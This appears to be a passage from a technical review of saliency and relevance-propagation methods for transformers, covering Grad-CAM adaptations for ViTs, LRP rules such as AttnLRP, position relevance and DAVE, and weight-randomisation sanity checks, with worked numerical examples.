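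Wall and colleagues see a basic mismatch between Grad-CAM and vision transformers because Grad-CAM assumes that each channel holds a meaningful pattern. This seems overstated, since the arithmetic needs only a grid and gradients, and channels in convolutional networks can also respond to several unrelated things. The sign of the activations is a more concrete difference. In ResNet-50, a ReLU precedes the last feature maps, so their values are never negative. A token's features can be negative, and a negative feature multiplied by a negative weight makes the patch brighter.

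### One adaptation in full

The following version of Grad-CAM uses the output of the first LayerNorm in block 12 of ViT-B/16. This array, F, has one row i per token and one column k per feature.

1. Run the image through the network, choose a class score y and store F.
2. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every number in F.
3. Drop the CLS row from F and from the gradients, which leaves 196 rows in each.
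4. Average each feature's gradient over the patches to get its weight, αₖ = (1/196) · Σᵢ ∂y/∂Fᵢₖ.
5. Add up the weighted features of each patch and replace negative totals with zero, Lᵢ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Fᵢₖ).
6. Arrange the 196 results in a 14 by 14 grid, row by row in the order in which the network cut up the image.
7. Enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels by interpolation and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

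A common variant instead uses the gradient at the CLS token as the weights, αₖ = ∂y/∂F_CLS,k, and leaves the other steps unchanged. An example with two patches and two features shows that the two methods can disagree completely.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1, activation | 2 | −1 |
| Patch 2, activation | 1 | 3 |
| Patch 1, gradient | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Patch 2, gradient | 0.2 | 0.4 |
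| CLS, gradient | 1 | −1 |

Averaging the gradients over the patches gives weights of 0.4 and 0.3, so patch 1 gets 0.5 and patch 2 gets 1.3. With the CLS gradients as weights, patch 1 gets 3 and patch 2 gets −2, which the ReLU sets to zero.

The patch average measures how the score would respond if a feature rose equally in every patch. The CLS variant measures how the score would respond if the feature rose in the CLS token, then looks for patches with the same feature. It therefore assumes that a feature means the same thing in a patch token as in CLS. This is plausible because all tokens pass through the same weights, but the design does not guarantee it.

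### Why the last block can give a blank map

The classifier in ViT-B/16 uses only the CLS token. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so after the attention step of block 12, patch tokens cannot affect the class score and their gradients are exactly zero. A patch-average map is therefore empty if it is taken from block 12's head output, second LayerNorm, feed-forward output or block output. The first LayerNorm output of block 12 still works because the attention step computes its keys and values from it.

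Software guides recommend different layers for Grad-CAM on a ViT. MMPretrain's *cam visualization* warns against using the output of the last attention block and gives the first LayerNorm of block 12 as an example. pytorch_grad_cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace 🤗 Image Classification Models* generally recommends the last layer before the classifier or pooling step, but its ViT recipe uses the output of the second-to-last block. In a 12-block ViT, that output is the input to the LayerNorm in MMPretrain's example, so the two choices differ only by that normalization.

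At the output of the last block, the CLS variant avoids a blank map, but the patch features still don't affect the class score. If the activations in the example came from this output, the patch gradients would be zero, but the CLS weights could still give patch 1 a value of 3. Replacing patch 1's features with any other numbers wouldn't change the class score. The map would show at most which patches have features similar to those that raise the class score when they appear in CLS. Cheng et al. (2025) point out that the tokens other than CLS in the last layer are untrained. The layer's weights do learn through CLS, but the classification task doesn't train them to produce useful patch tokens at the output.

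Published maps don't always match their stated formula. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (Shahi and Bagale, 2025) applies the patch average to the feed-forward output of the last block of ViT-B/16. If the classifier used only the CLS token, the map would be empty. But the paper reports that 60.5% of the strongest values fell within a rough outline of the lungs for bacterial pneumonia, compared with 17.2% for normal X-rays. The paper does not specify which tokens its custom classifier used. Either they included the patch tokens, or the computation differed from the formula.

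Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, appear to have used the second LayerNorm of the last block, which has the same problem. They selected the brightest pixels in each map, as many as a hand-drawn outline contained, and measured the share that fell inside the outline. A random map would score the fraction of the image that the outline covers.

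| | Random map | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of pets | 29.7% | 31.3% | 45.8% |
| X-rays of COVID patients | 18.1% | 19.5% | 26.6% |

The ViT maps are barely better than chance. This could be because they came from an uninformative layer or because the network relied on areas outside the outlines. We would need maps from an earlier layer of the same network to tell which.

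### Depth loosens the tie to place

Deeper layers of a convolutional network such as ResNet-50 have lower resolution, so their Grad-CAM maps look coarser. A ViT's map from block 11 looks as fine as one from block 1, even though the tokens have mixed and are less closely tied to their places in the image.

The more strongly tokens mix, the weaker each token's tie to its original image patch. If a patch token keeps 90% of its content in every block and takes the rest from other tokens, 0.9¹², or 28%, of its content is its own after 12 blocks, ignoring any that leaves and later returns. If it keeps 95%, 54% remains. Wall and colleagues say that mixing weakens the spatial structure with depth, but they do not measure this. One way to measure it would be to change a single image patch and record how much each token changes in every block.

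Choosing a layer is again a compromise, because gradients are more reliable in deep blocks but the tokens there may be less local. Wall and colleagues made maps for one photograph of a terrier using every candidate layer in every block of ViT-B/16. Intermediate blocks often produced more plausible maps than the last one, and some maps looked almost inverted, with the surroundings bright and the dog dark. These results come from a single photograph, so they cannot establish a general rule about layers.

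### Swin and models without a CLS token

A Swin transformer resembles a convolutional network more closely than a standard ViT does. It restricts attention to small windows of tokens. It also merges neighbouring tokens between stages, which shrinks the token grid to 7 by 7 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It has no CLS token, so it averages the final tokens and passes the result to a linear layer, as ResNet-50 does with its last feature maps.

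In Swin, every final token has a gradient, and a Grad-CAM map from the final LayerNorm matches CAM. Both pytorch_grad_cam and MMPretrain use this layer for Swin. The map divides the score among the tokens, but the attention windows shift from block to block, so information still spreads between image locations.

The same reasoning covers a plain ViT that averages its patch tokens instead of reading CLS. Englebert (2023) notes in *Explaining Through Transformer Input Sampling* that reading the class from CLS limits CAM methods that need the embeddings before a final pooling step. Some models, such as DeiT, also have a distillation token, which helps them learn from another network. This token has to be removed along with CLS because neither corresponds to a location in the image.

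### Maps for words and captions

Vision-language models also change the score y that the map explains. CLIP usually encodes images and captions separately. We can apply Grad-CAM to the tokens of its image encoder, with y as the similarity between the image and a text such as "a dog".

Wall and colleagues describe a method called CLIP-ES, which takes the gradient of the softmax probability rather than the raw score. For the scores of 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "car" from the first section, its channel weights are proportional to

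dog − 0.88 · cat − 0.12 · car,

where each name stands for the ordinary Grad-CAM weight of that class. The map then shows mostly what favours "dog" over "cat", much as contrastive LRP does. CLIP-ES also compared reading the image from CLS with averaging the patch tokens. The average produced more complete and accurate outlines, while CLS produced sharper maps that left out more of the object.

Some other models join the two encoders by cross-attention, in which each word's token collects information from the patches. The queries come from the text, and the keys and values come from the image. The attention matrix has one row per word and one column per patch, so we can arrange each word's row into a map. Later arrays in the cross-attention block have only one row per word, which we cannot arrange in a grid. Besides the attention matrix, only the LayerNorm output on the image side keeps the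 patches separate.

Let Aₕ(j, i) be the attention weight from word j to patch i in head h. One version of Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over the patches to get a weight αₕⱼ for each head, then computes

Lⱼ(i) = ReLU(Σₕ αₕⱼ · Aₕ(j, i)).

Wall and colleagues show that Grad-CAM maps for BLIP differ between words and between layers, using the caption "A dog on a white bed" and a score for how well the caption matches the picture. Intermediate layers gave more localised maps, while in later layers some words' maps became diffuse or vanished. This happens for the same reason that the last block of a ViT gives a blank map, since the matching score depends only on the CLS token on the text side.

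One remedy takes the head weights from the gradients of that CLS token but displays the chosen word's attention. In the last layer, that attention no longer affects the score, which is the same weakness as in the CLS variant above. Other methods multiply each attention weight by its own gradient, as in the gradient-weighted maps of the previous section. ALBEF is an image-and-text model whose version of Grad-CAM several later papers adopted. It averages its cross-attention maps over all the words, so the result no longer shows which word a region supports.

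### What published papers report

In April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers since 2021 that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. About 550 of these were available from a major computer vision archive, the NeurIPS conference or the journal *IEEE Access*. They read these 550, found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a transformer, and sorted those by the support each gave for its method.

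| Support for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cites only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justifies the adaptation, or explicitly adopts one from earlier work | 26 |
| Cites a paper with an adaptation, without saying that it used it | 18 |
| Cites only the pytorch-grad-cam software | 17 |
| Cites nothing for the method | 13 |

The 26 papers in the second row contain 13 distinct adaptations. Eight of the other 13 papers followed ALBEF and three followed Chefer and colleagues, so no single convention has become standard.

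Researchers have many candidate maps to choose from. The audit's illustrations use 13 versions per block: six arrays with two kinds of weight each, plus raw attention. Over 12 blocks, that makes 156 maps for one image, one class and one ViT-B/16, consistent with the audit's estimate of "well over 100". Some of these maps are blank, but the count also leaves out other choices, such as whether to apply the ReLU before or after summing the heads. A researcher could try several maps and publish the one that looks best, perhaps without noticing that this was a choice.

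The choice of feature map also limits comparisons between methods. When Chefer and colleagues tested their method against Grad-CAM, they used the CLS row of the last attention layer as the feature map because it was the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM. Their results therefore show an advantage only over that version of Grad-CAM.

The audit measures only what papers report, so some of the 101 papers may have used a sound implementation without citing or describing it. Ten of the 175 papers studied hybrid networks, whose convolutional layers may supply ordinary feature maps. The sample covers a limited set of sources, and Wall and colleagues had to infer some details from incomplete descriptions. They did not test whether any map was faithful. The illustrations show that the choices can matter, but not how often they would change a paper's conclusion.

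Still, 135 of the papers used the maps only as visualisations, where a reader has little besides the description to go on. To make such a map reproducible, a paper needs to give:

- the network, and which tokens its classifier reads
- the block, and the exact array within it
- the score whose gradient it uses, before or after the softmax, and any word or caption that the score depends on
- the treatment of CLS and other tokens that have no place in the image
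- the source of the weights, and how it combines features, heads, words and layers
- the steps from token values to picture, including the order of the patches, the interpolation and the rescaling

Citing the original Grad-CAM paper gives almost none of the details of how a transformer's map was computed. A caption could give most of them in one sentence: "Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with a CLS classifier, first LayerNorm output of block 12, gradient of the 'dog' logit averaged over the 196 patch tokens, CLS dropped, ReLU after summing the features, bilinear enlargement from 14 by 14, rescaled from 0 to 1."

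## Relevance propagation through transformers

To use Grad-CAM on a transformer, we have to choose a block and an array within it. LRP avoids that choice by carrying the class score back to the patches or pixels, but it needs a rule for every operation. The rules for convolutional networks don't cover LayerNorm and attention, which are in every transformer block. Gradient times input matches LRP's basic rule in ReLU networks, but it doesn't conserve relevance through either one of these operations.

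### Where conservation breaks

LayerNorm discards the overall size of a token's features, so it turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). If the class score is three times the first output plus the second, it is 2 in both cases.

The products of gradient and input sum to the rate at which the score changes when all the inputs are scaled by the same factor. Here that rate is zero, so the products sum to zero even though the score is 2. With two features, each product is itself zero. With the 768 features of a ViT-B/16 token, individual products can be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

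*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) calculates exactly how much relevance is lost in LayerNorm. The fraction that remains is ε/(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 remains.

Inside a block, the residual connections carry some relevance around each LayerNorm. But ViT-B/16 also applies a LayerNorm just before the classifier, and no residual connection bypasses that one. So at the output of the last block, the products of gradient and activation sum to almost zero for every image and class.

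Attention poses a different problem because a head multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the tokens. In a simple example, each token is a single number that serves as its own key and value. Patch 1 is 1, patch 2 is 0, and the token that the head updates has a query of 1.1. The products of query and key, called attention logits, are 1.1 and 0, so the softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The head's output is 0.75, and we set the class score to 16 times that, or 12.

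Gradient times input gives patch 1 a relevance of 15.3 and the query token 3.3, for a total of 18.6. The surplus of 6.6 arises because patch 1 raises the score through both its value and the attention its key attracts. Ali and colleagues show that the surplus is twice the covariance between the logits and the values, multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output. They assume centred inputs, but their general formula gives the same expression without that assumption. The surplus is positive if a head attends most to tokens that raise the score and negative if it attends most to tokens that lower it, so gradient times input gives some heads too much relevance and others too little.

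### Holding the weights fixed

The remedy of Ali and colleagues is to treat two quantities from the forward pass as constants: the attention weights and the factor by which LayerNorm rescales a token. What remains is linear, so the basic rule applies. If pᵢⱼ is the fixed weight with which output j draws on token i, that token receives the fraction

xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₕ xₕpₕⱼ

of the output's relevance. In the example, patch 1 gets all 12, while patch 2 and the query token get nothing.

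For LayerNorm, fixing the factor leaves only the subtraction of the mean. Feature i then receives the fraction

xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / Σₕ xₕ(δₕⱼ − 1/N),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of features. (The paper defines N as the number of tokens, but LayerNorm in a ViT averages over the features of one token.) The features 3 and 1 get relevances of 3 and −1, which add up to the score of 2. The features 6 and 2 get the same.

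To apply both rules, the software marks the weights and the factor as constants, an operation called detaching, and then computes ordinary gradient times input, so neither rule needs its own backward code. Detaching also simplifies the gradient, so explaining a film-review sentence took 0.012 seconds instead of 0.017.

With both rules, the relevance of the inputs followed the output score much more closely than without them. Ali and colleagues attributed the remaining mismatch to biases. On images of handwritten digits, the sums from gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the score.

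They also tested how well the maps rank the parts of an input. Starting from an empty input, they added the parts from most to least relevant and averaged the model's probability for the correct class over the steps. A higher average means a better ranking. The digit images come from MNIST, a standard dataset. Each image was divided into small regions, which a two-layer graph transformer processed as nodes.

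| | Film-review sentences | Molecules | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the LayerNorm rule, which holds the normalisation factor constant. The attention rule, which holds the attention weights constant, changes little on its own and slightly lowers the score for molecules. Gradient times input ranked the parts of the digits almost as well as the full method, even though its sums were badly wrong, so a method can rank parts well without conserving relevance. None of the models was a vision transformer.

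The tests used ordinary gradients for the feed-forward networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early implementations had no LRP rule for the activation function in these networks. In a ViT this is usually the GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU. For an input of −1, the GELU outputs −0.16 but has a slope of −0.08, so gradient times input gives +0.08, which has the wrong sign. LRP instead multiplies the input by the ratio of output to input, here 0.16, which gives the correct value of −0.16. Comparisons that use the early implementations may therefore understate what the approach can do.

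A map computed with the attention weights held fixed shows which tokens supplied the content that produced the score. It does not show why each head attended where it did.

### AttnLRP

AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues published in 2024, tries to include that missing part. It sends relevance through the attention weights as well as through the values. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its rules for attention, which work in three steps:

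1. The head's output is a sum of products, each a weight times a value. Divide the output's relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then give half of each share to the weight and half to the value.
2. Carry the relevance of the weights back through the softmax to the logits.
3. Each logit is a sum of products of query and key features. Divide its relevance in the same way, half to the query and half to the key.

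The rule for step 2 comes from a Taylor expansion. If Aᵢ is the weight that the softmax computes from the logits z, its slope with respect to logit k is Aᵢ(δᵢₖ − Aₖ). Near the actual logits, Aᵢ is therefore approximately a constant plus the sum of zₖAᵢ(δᵢₖ − Aₖ) over all k. Dividing logit k's term by Aᵢ gives its fraction of the relevance of Aᵢ, which is zₖ(δᵢₖ − Aₖ). Adding up what logit k receives from all the weights gives

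R(zₖ) = zₖ · (R(Aₖ) − Aₖ · Σᵢ R(Aᵢ)).

In the one-head example, step 1 divides the 12 into 6 for patch 1's value and 6 for its weight. Patch 2's product is zero, so it gets nothing. In step 2, the first logit gets 1.1 · (6 − 0.75 · 6) = 1.65 and the second gets zero. The other 4.35 goes to the constant in the Taylor expansion, so no token receives it. Step 3 splits the 1.65 evenly between the query and patch 1's key, so patch 1 ends with 6.8 and the query token with 0.8.

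AttnLRP can run in a single backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses it on forecasting models, describes the efficient form as the input times a modified gradient. The software changes only the local derivatives at attention, normalisation and nonlinear functions. Where two activations are multiplied, it halves the gradient. In the example, the gradient of the score with respect to the first weight is 16. Half of that, multiplied by the weight of 0.75, gives 6, the same as the rule in step 1. At the softmax, the ordinary gradient already gives the formula above.

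Because the method takes little compute, researchers can also apply it while a model runs. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score the tokens of language models that also process images.

### Should relevance pass through the softmax?

The case for AttnLRP is that the score depends on where attention goes, which queries and keys determine. Suppose an early block copies evidence of a bird's beak into the CLS token, changing the CLS query so that a later head attends to the wings. Without the beak, the head might have attended to the sky. A rule that treats the attention weights as constants assigns the beak no relevance for directing attention to the wings.

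The one-head example shows the drawbacks of each choice. The last row shows how much the score falls when we set one number to zero and recompute everything.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Query token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 15.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 18.6 |
| Weights held fixed | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| AttnLRP | 6.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Fall in the score | 12 | 0 | 4 | |

The query affects the score, because with a query of zero both weights would be 0.5 and the score would be 8. Fixing the weights misses this effect entirely. AttnLRP recovers only a fifth of it, gives patch 1 little more than half the relevance it had with fixed weights, and leaves over a third of the score unattributed.

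You and colleagues describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving relevance locally. That is true of the product rule but not of the softmax rule, and the loss can be large in real networks. *HiLRP*, a September 2026 paper on vision transformers, reports that AttnLRP's softmax rule retained only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for fixed weights. *HiLRP* keeps the weights fixed by default, even though the softmax rule located objects better on ViT-B. It attributes that advantage to AttnLRP counting the attention from the CLS token twice. If that is right, AttnLRP's map is partly a map of attention and no longer divides up the class score.

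The October 2025 paper by You and colleagues makes two separate arguments against AttnLRP. One is that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, because its map can differ between two networks that compute the same function. They multiply three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24:

| Order of multiplication | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 · 3) · 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
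| 2 · (3 · 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Each multiplication splits its relevance equally between its two factors, so the input multiplied last receives the most. But the order of multiplication doesn't change the product, and setting any one of the inputs to zero reduces it from 24 to 0.

To test this in a network, You and colleagues built two attention models without a softmax. One multiplies queries by keys first, and the other multiplies keys by values first. The models share weights and compute the same function, and both recognised MNIST digits with 85% accuracy. The researchers compared each map with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one pixel is set to zero. The table gives the correlations.

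| | Between the two models | With leave-one-out, first model | With leave-one-out, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |

AttnLRP clearly fails the requirement. Integrated Gradients meets it and agrees even less well with leave-one-out, so invariance doesn't guarantee a good map.

The argument doesn't favour fixed weights either, because they make the split depend on the grouping even more than AttnLRP does. If we treat 2 · 3 as a fixed weight on the 4, the 4 gets all 24 and the other two inputs get nothing. If we treat 3 · 4 as the fixed weight, the 2 gets all 24. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax sits between the two multiplications, so we can't regroup them, and You and colleagues claim only that standard attention may have the same problem.

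The second argument concerns AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the actual logits. That slope can be a poor guide to what happens when an input disappears. Suppose two logits are both 10, so each weight is 0.5. Lowering one logit to zero would move almost all the attention to the other and change each weight by about 0.5. Extrapolating from the slope gives a change of 2.5, which is impossible for weights between 0 and 1. You et al. add that equal weights may only be the softmax's default output when the logits contain no information, and in that case AttnLRP still passes relevance back through those logits.

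They compared the two approaches on BERT models that classify film reviews, using single sentences from SST and much longer reviews from IMDB. They computed leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time. They also removed tokens in order of relevance, in groups of 16 for IMDB, and measured the effect on the models' predictions.

| | SST, AttnLRP | SST, fixed weights | IMDB, AttnLRP | IMDB, fixed weights |
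|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with leave-one-out | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | 0.88 | 1.00 | 3.72 | 3.73 |
| Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.22 | −2.64 | −3.02 |
| Difference between the two removal scores | 0.83 | 0.79 | 6.36 | 6.75 |

On SST, holding the weights fixed more than doubles the correlation with leave-one-out, although AttnLRP is better at finding the tokens whose removal does the most damage. On IMDB, the correlations are nearly equal.

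You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. Their SST results fit this conclusion, because fixing the weights only in the last six of BERT's 12 layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than fixing them in every layer. On IMDB, however, fixing the weights in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best results, about 0.30, came from fixing them only in the first seven to nine layers.

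Leave-one-out is also a doubtful standard. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", removing either may barely change the output, even though the prediction depends on the two together. When rankings are judged by the difference between the removal scores, leave-one-out gets 0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDB, below both versions of LRP. The 2024 paper on AttnLRP preferred tests of this kind, and You and colleagues acknowledge that AttnLRP did better than fixed weights on those tests.

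The choice therefore depends on what we want to explain. Fixed weights are better for dividing up a class score, because they lose less of it and have a clear meaning. Passing relevance through the softmax makes sense for explaining why the model attended where it did, but AttnLRP gives only a rough local estimate of that. A combined approach may be possible, since the IMDB results suggest that the best rule differs between layers. You and colleagues suggest a rule that treats the whole attention block as one unit.

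### Relevance for positions

Attention alone would treat image patches as an unordered set, so a transformer needs position encodings to represent where each patch is. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods drop the relevance that belongs to these encodings.

ViT-B/16 adds a learned position vector to each patch token. Suppose that one feature has a value of 3 in the token and 1 in the position vector, and that their sum of 4 receives a relevance of 8. The epsilon rule assigns 6 to the token and 2 to the position vector. A map that traces only the token's relevance back to the pixels omits the 2 assigned to the position vector.

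How much relevance is lost depends on where propagation stops. Ali and colleagues used vectors with positions already added as their inputs, so their maps include the relevance of both tokens and positions but don't separate the two. The claim that all earlier methods ignore positions is therefore too strong for position encodings added at the input.

Many language models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position. The input therefore has no position vector to receive relevance. Bakish and colleagues give each rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key, and they keep a separate total for each layer. ALiBi, another encoding, adds a number to each logit according to the distance between the two tokens, and the rule for it divides relevance between the original logit and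 the added number in proportion to their values. Both rules need relevance to pass through the softmax, because positions would receive none if the attention weights were treated as fixed.

The final map adds the positive relevance of a patch's content to the positive relevance of its position. The map therefore does not conserve relevance, although the paper proves that the rules themselves do. For example, a feature with a content relevance of 5 and a position relevance of −2 contributes 5 to the map instead of 3.

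The June 2025 paper tested the method on ImageNet with three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers. All values are percentages. Higher values are better in the first removal test, and lower values are better in the second.

| | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevance that belongs to positions | 16.8 | 22.4 | 9.2 |
| Least relevant removed first: AttnLRP | 43.8 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
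| Least relevant removed first: with positions | 50.1 | 53.5 | 55.0 |
| Most relevant removed first: AttnLRP | 2.8 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Most relevant removed first: with positions | 3.6 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Intersection over union: AttnLRP | 52.9 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| Intersection over union: with positions | 55.9 | 51.7 | 51.4 |

Adding positions helps in most of these comparisons. The maps of positions alone also cover more of the object, while AttnLRP's maps tend to highlight a few patches, such as a bird's beak. But DeiT adds its position vectors at the input, and the paper doesn't report a map taken from the sum of content and position. That map would show how much of the gain comes from treating the two separately.

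The results for text are more surprising, because a map of position relevance alone scored almost as high as AttnLRP. When Bakish and colleagues added tokens in order of relevance for a LLaMA-2 language model that classified IMDB reviews, the position map scored 0.771, AttnLRP 0.779 and the combined map 0.796. They take this as a sign that positions hold an important part of the signal.

Another possible explanation is that the position map mostly marks tokens whose queries and keys were relevant, for any reason. The rotary rule gives the position half of the relevance that the query and key carry, whether or not the position mattered. For example, a token at position zero undergoes no rotation, yet its position would still get half. The paper also overstates the reduction in error for the smallest language model. The 51% it reports is for the position map alone, and the full method's reduction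 is 39%.

One of the paper's theoretical examples has a similar weakness. In it, attention depends only on position and every token has the same constant value. AttnLRP assigns zero to every token, which Bakish and colleagues call unfaithful. But changing the tokens could not change that model's output, so zero seems right for their content. The positions do deserve credit, and a separate map could show this clearly, but adding their relevance to the content map suggests that the tokens themselves mattered. For a photograph, moving the object and checking whether the score changes would test directly whether position matters.

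### DAVE and the patch grid

In vision transformers, maps that continue to the pixels can also show a grid pattern regardless of what the picture shows, because every patch passes through the same learned weights. DAVE, which Wróbel and colleagues published in February 2026, is designed to remove such patterns along with other unstable parts of the gradient.

The method starts by writing each layer as

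F(X) = L(X) · X + B,

where L(X) is a linear operation that depends on the input and B is a constant. For attention, L contains the attention weights. For the GELU, it is the ratio of output to input. By the product rule, the derivative of the layer has two parts:

derivative = L(X) + (change in L as X changes) · X.

Wróbel and colleagues call the first part the effective transformation and the second the operator variation. In the one-head example, gradient times input gave patch 1 a relevance of 15.3, of which 12 comes from the effective transformation and 3.3 from the variation. The query token's relevance of 3.3 comes entirely from the variation. DAVE discards the variation because it can change sharply with tiny changes in the image.

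For attention and LayerNorm, this is the same choice that Ali and colleagues made in 2022, and *Playing the Network Backward* groups the two methods together for that reason. The averaging that follows is new:

1. Change the image slightly by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it by up to a tenth of its width and height, and flipping it left to right half the time. Add random noise.
2. Compute the effective transformation of the whole network for the chosen class, which gives one weight per pixel value.
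3. Undo the rotation, shift and flip on these weights.
4. Repeat this 50 times, average the weights and multiply the result by the original image.

Averaging explanation maps over shifted copies of an image, after undoing each shift, spreads out artefacts from the patch grid. The grid stays fixed to the frame while the picture moves, so undoing each shift puts the grid lines in a different place. If an artefact has a strength of 8 in one column of every 16-pixel patch, averaging over 16 equally likely horizontal shifts turns it into a uniform 0.5. A weight of 2 on a dog's ear moves with the ear, so it returns to the same place each time and its average remains 2.

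The paper tests DAVE on locating objects and on deleting the least important pixels first. On ViT-B/16, DAVE placed 60.2% of its positive values on the correct image in a grid of four, compared with 58.4% for AttnLRP. In the example where a small rotation and shift changed LeGrad's map, AttnLRP's map also changed, but DAVE still marked the same features. This stability is largely by design, because DAVE averages over small rotations and shifts.

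Averaging takes about 50 forward and backward passes per map instead of one. The noise can also be much stronger than the paper's word "small" suggests. For ordinary ViTs, the strongest setting halves the pixel values and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.87. If the original pixels have a standard deviation of 1, halving reduces it to 0.5, so the noise is stronger than the remaining picture. The map therefore partly describes how the network treats noisy pictures, and its values no longer add up to the score for the original picture. As with gradient times input, a pixel with value zero gets no relevance.

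DAVE therefore shows which pixels the network uses consistently across slightly altered versions of a picture. This helps find stable visual features, but it omits the route through the queries and keys. DAVE can also hide evidence that the network used. The grid pattern is part of how the network computes its score, as Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge, even if it is not very informative about a particular image. And if a network responds to a hospital tag only when the tag is in one corner, shifting and flipping the picture will often remove that response, so the average understates a cue that the network relied on for the original image.

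## Does the map depend on what the network has learned?

An edge detector can mark the outline of a dog without using any classifier, and its output can look much like an explanation map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed this resemblance by placing the two side by side. To check whether a map depends on the network at all, the paper proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, it cannot explain anything the network learned.

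### Randomising the layers

The test works from the output towards the input:

1. Make a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a second version, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time, kept the others trained, and got similar results. They tested Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

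They used four measures of similarity. Two are rank correlations between pixel values, one keeping their signs and the other using absolute values. The third, structural similarity (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. A gradient map compared with random noise scored almost exactly zero on all four.

| Method | What happened as the layers became random |
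|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed, but SSIM stayed high on Inception v3 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The signs changed almost at once, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradients and Grad-CAM pass and that the two guided methods fail. But Grad-CAM's SSIM results in their study are similar to those of the guided methods, which makes its pass less clear. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, so two maps can share large uniform areas even if their bright regions differ.

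Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the guided methods' maps identical when randomisation reached the early layers. The claim that guided backpropagation's maps never change is therefore too strong. But when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, the method still gave the same map, so it does miss changes in the layers that decide between classes.

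Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed greatly from those of networks trained on the true labels, and their Grad-CAM maps were more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit.

### How the image keeps a map stable

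Gradient times input shows why the similarity measures can disagree. Suppose four pixels keep their values while randomisation changes their gradients.

| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Product | Random gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −5 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The large pixel values dominate the products, so the absolute values of the products have the same order in both networks and their rank correlation is 1. With the signs included, the correlation falls to 0.2, so a map that shows only absolute values hides most of the change.

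In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly objected to an early version of the study that Integrated Gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs. The signed comparison is fairer when the sign separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. But someone looking at an unsigned heatmap still can't tell the trained network from the random one.

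Convolution can also make an untrained network mark edges. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, and a ReLU and a sum follow. For a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 5 and 5, only the middle difference is positive, so the gradients are 0, −1, 1 and 0. The gradient map marks the step from dark to light even though the filter is untrained.

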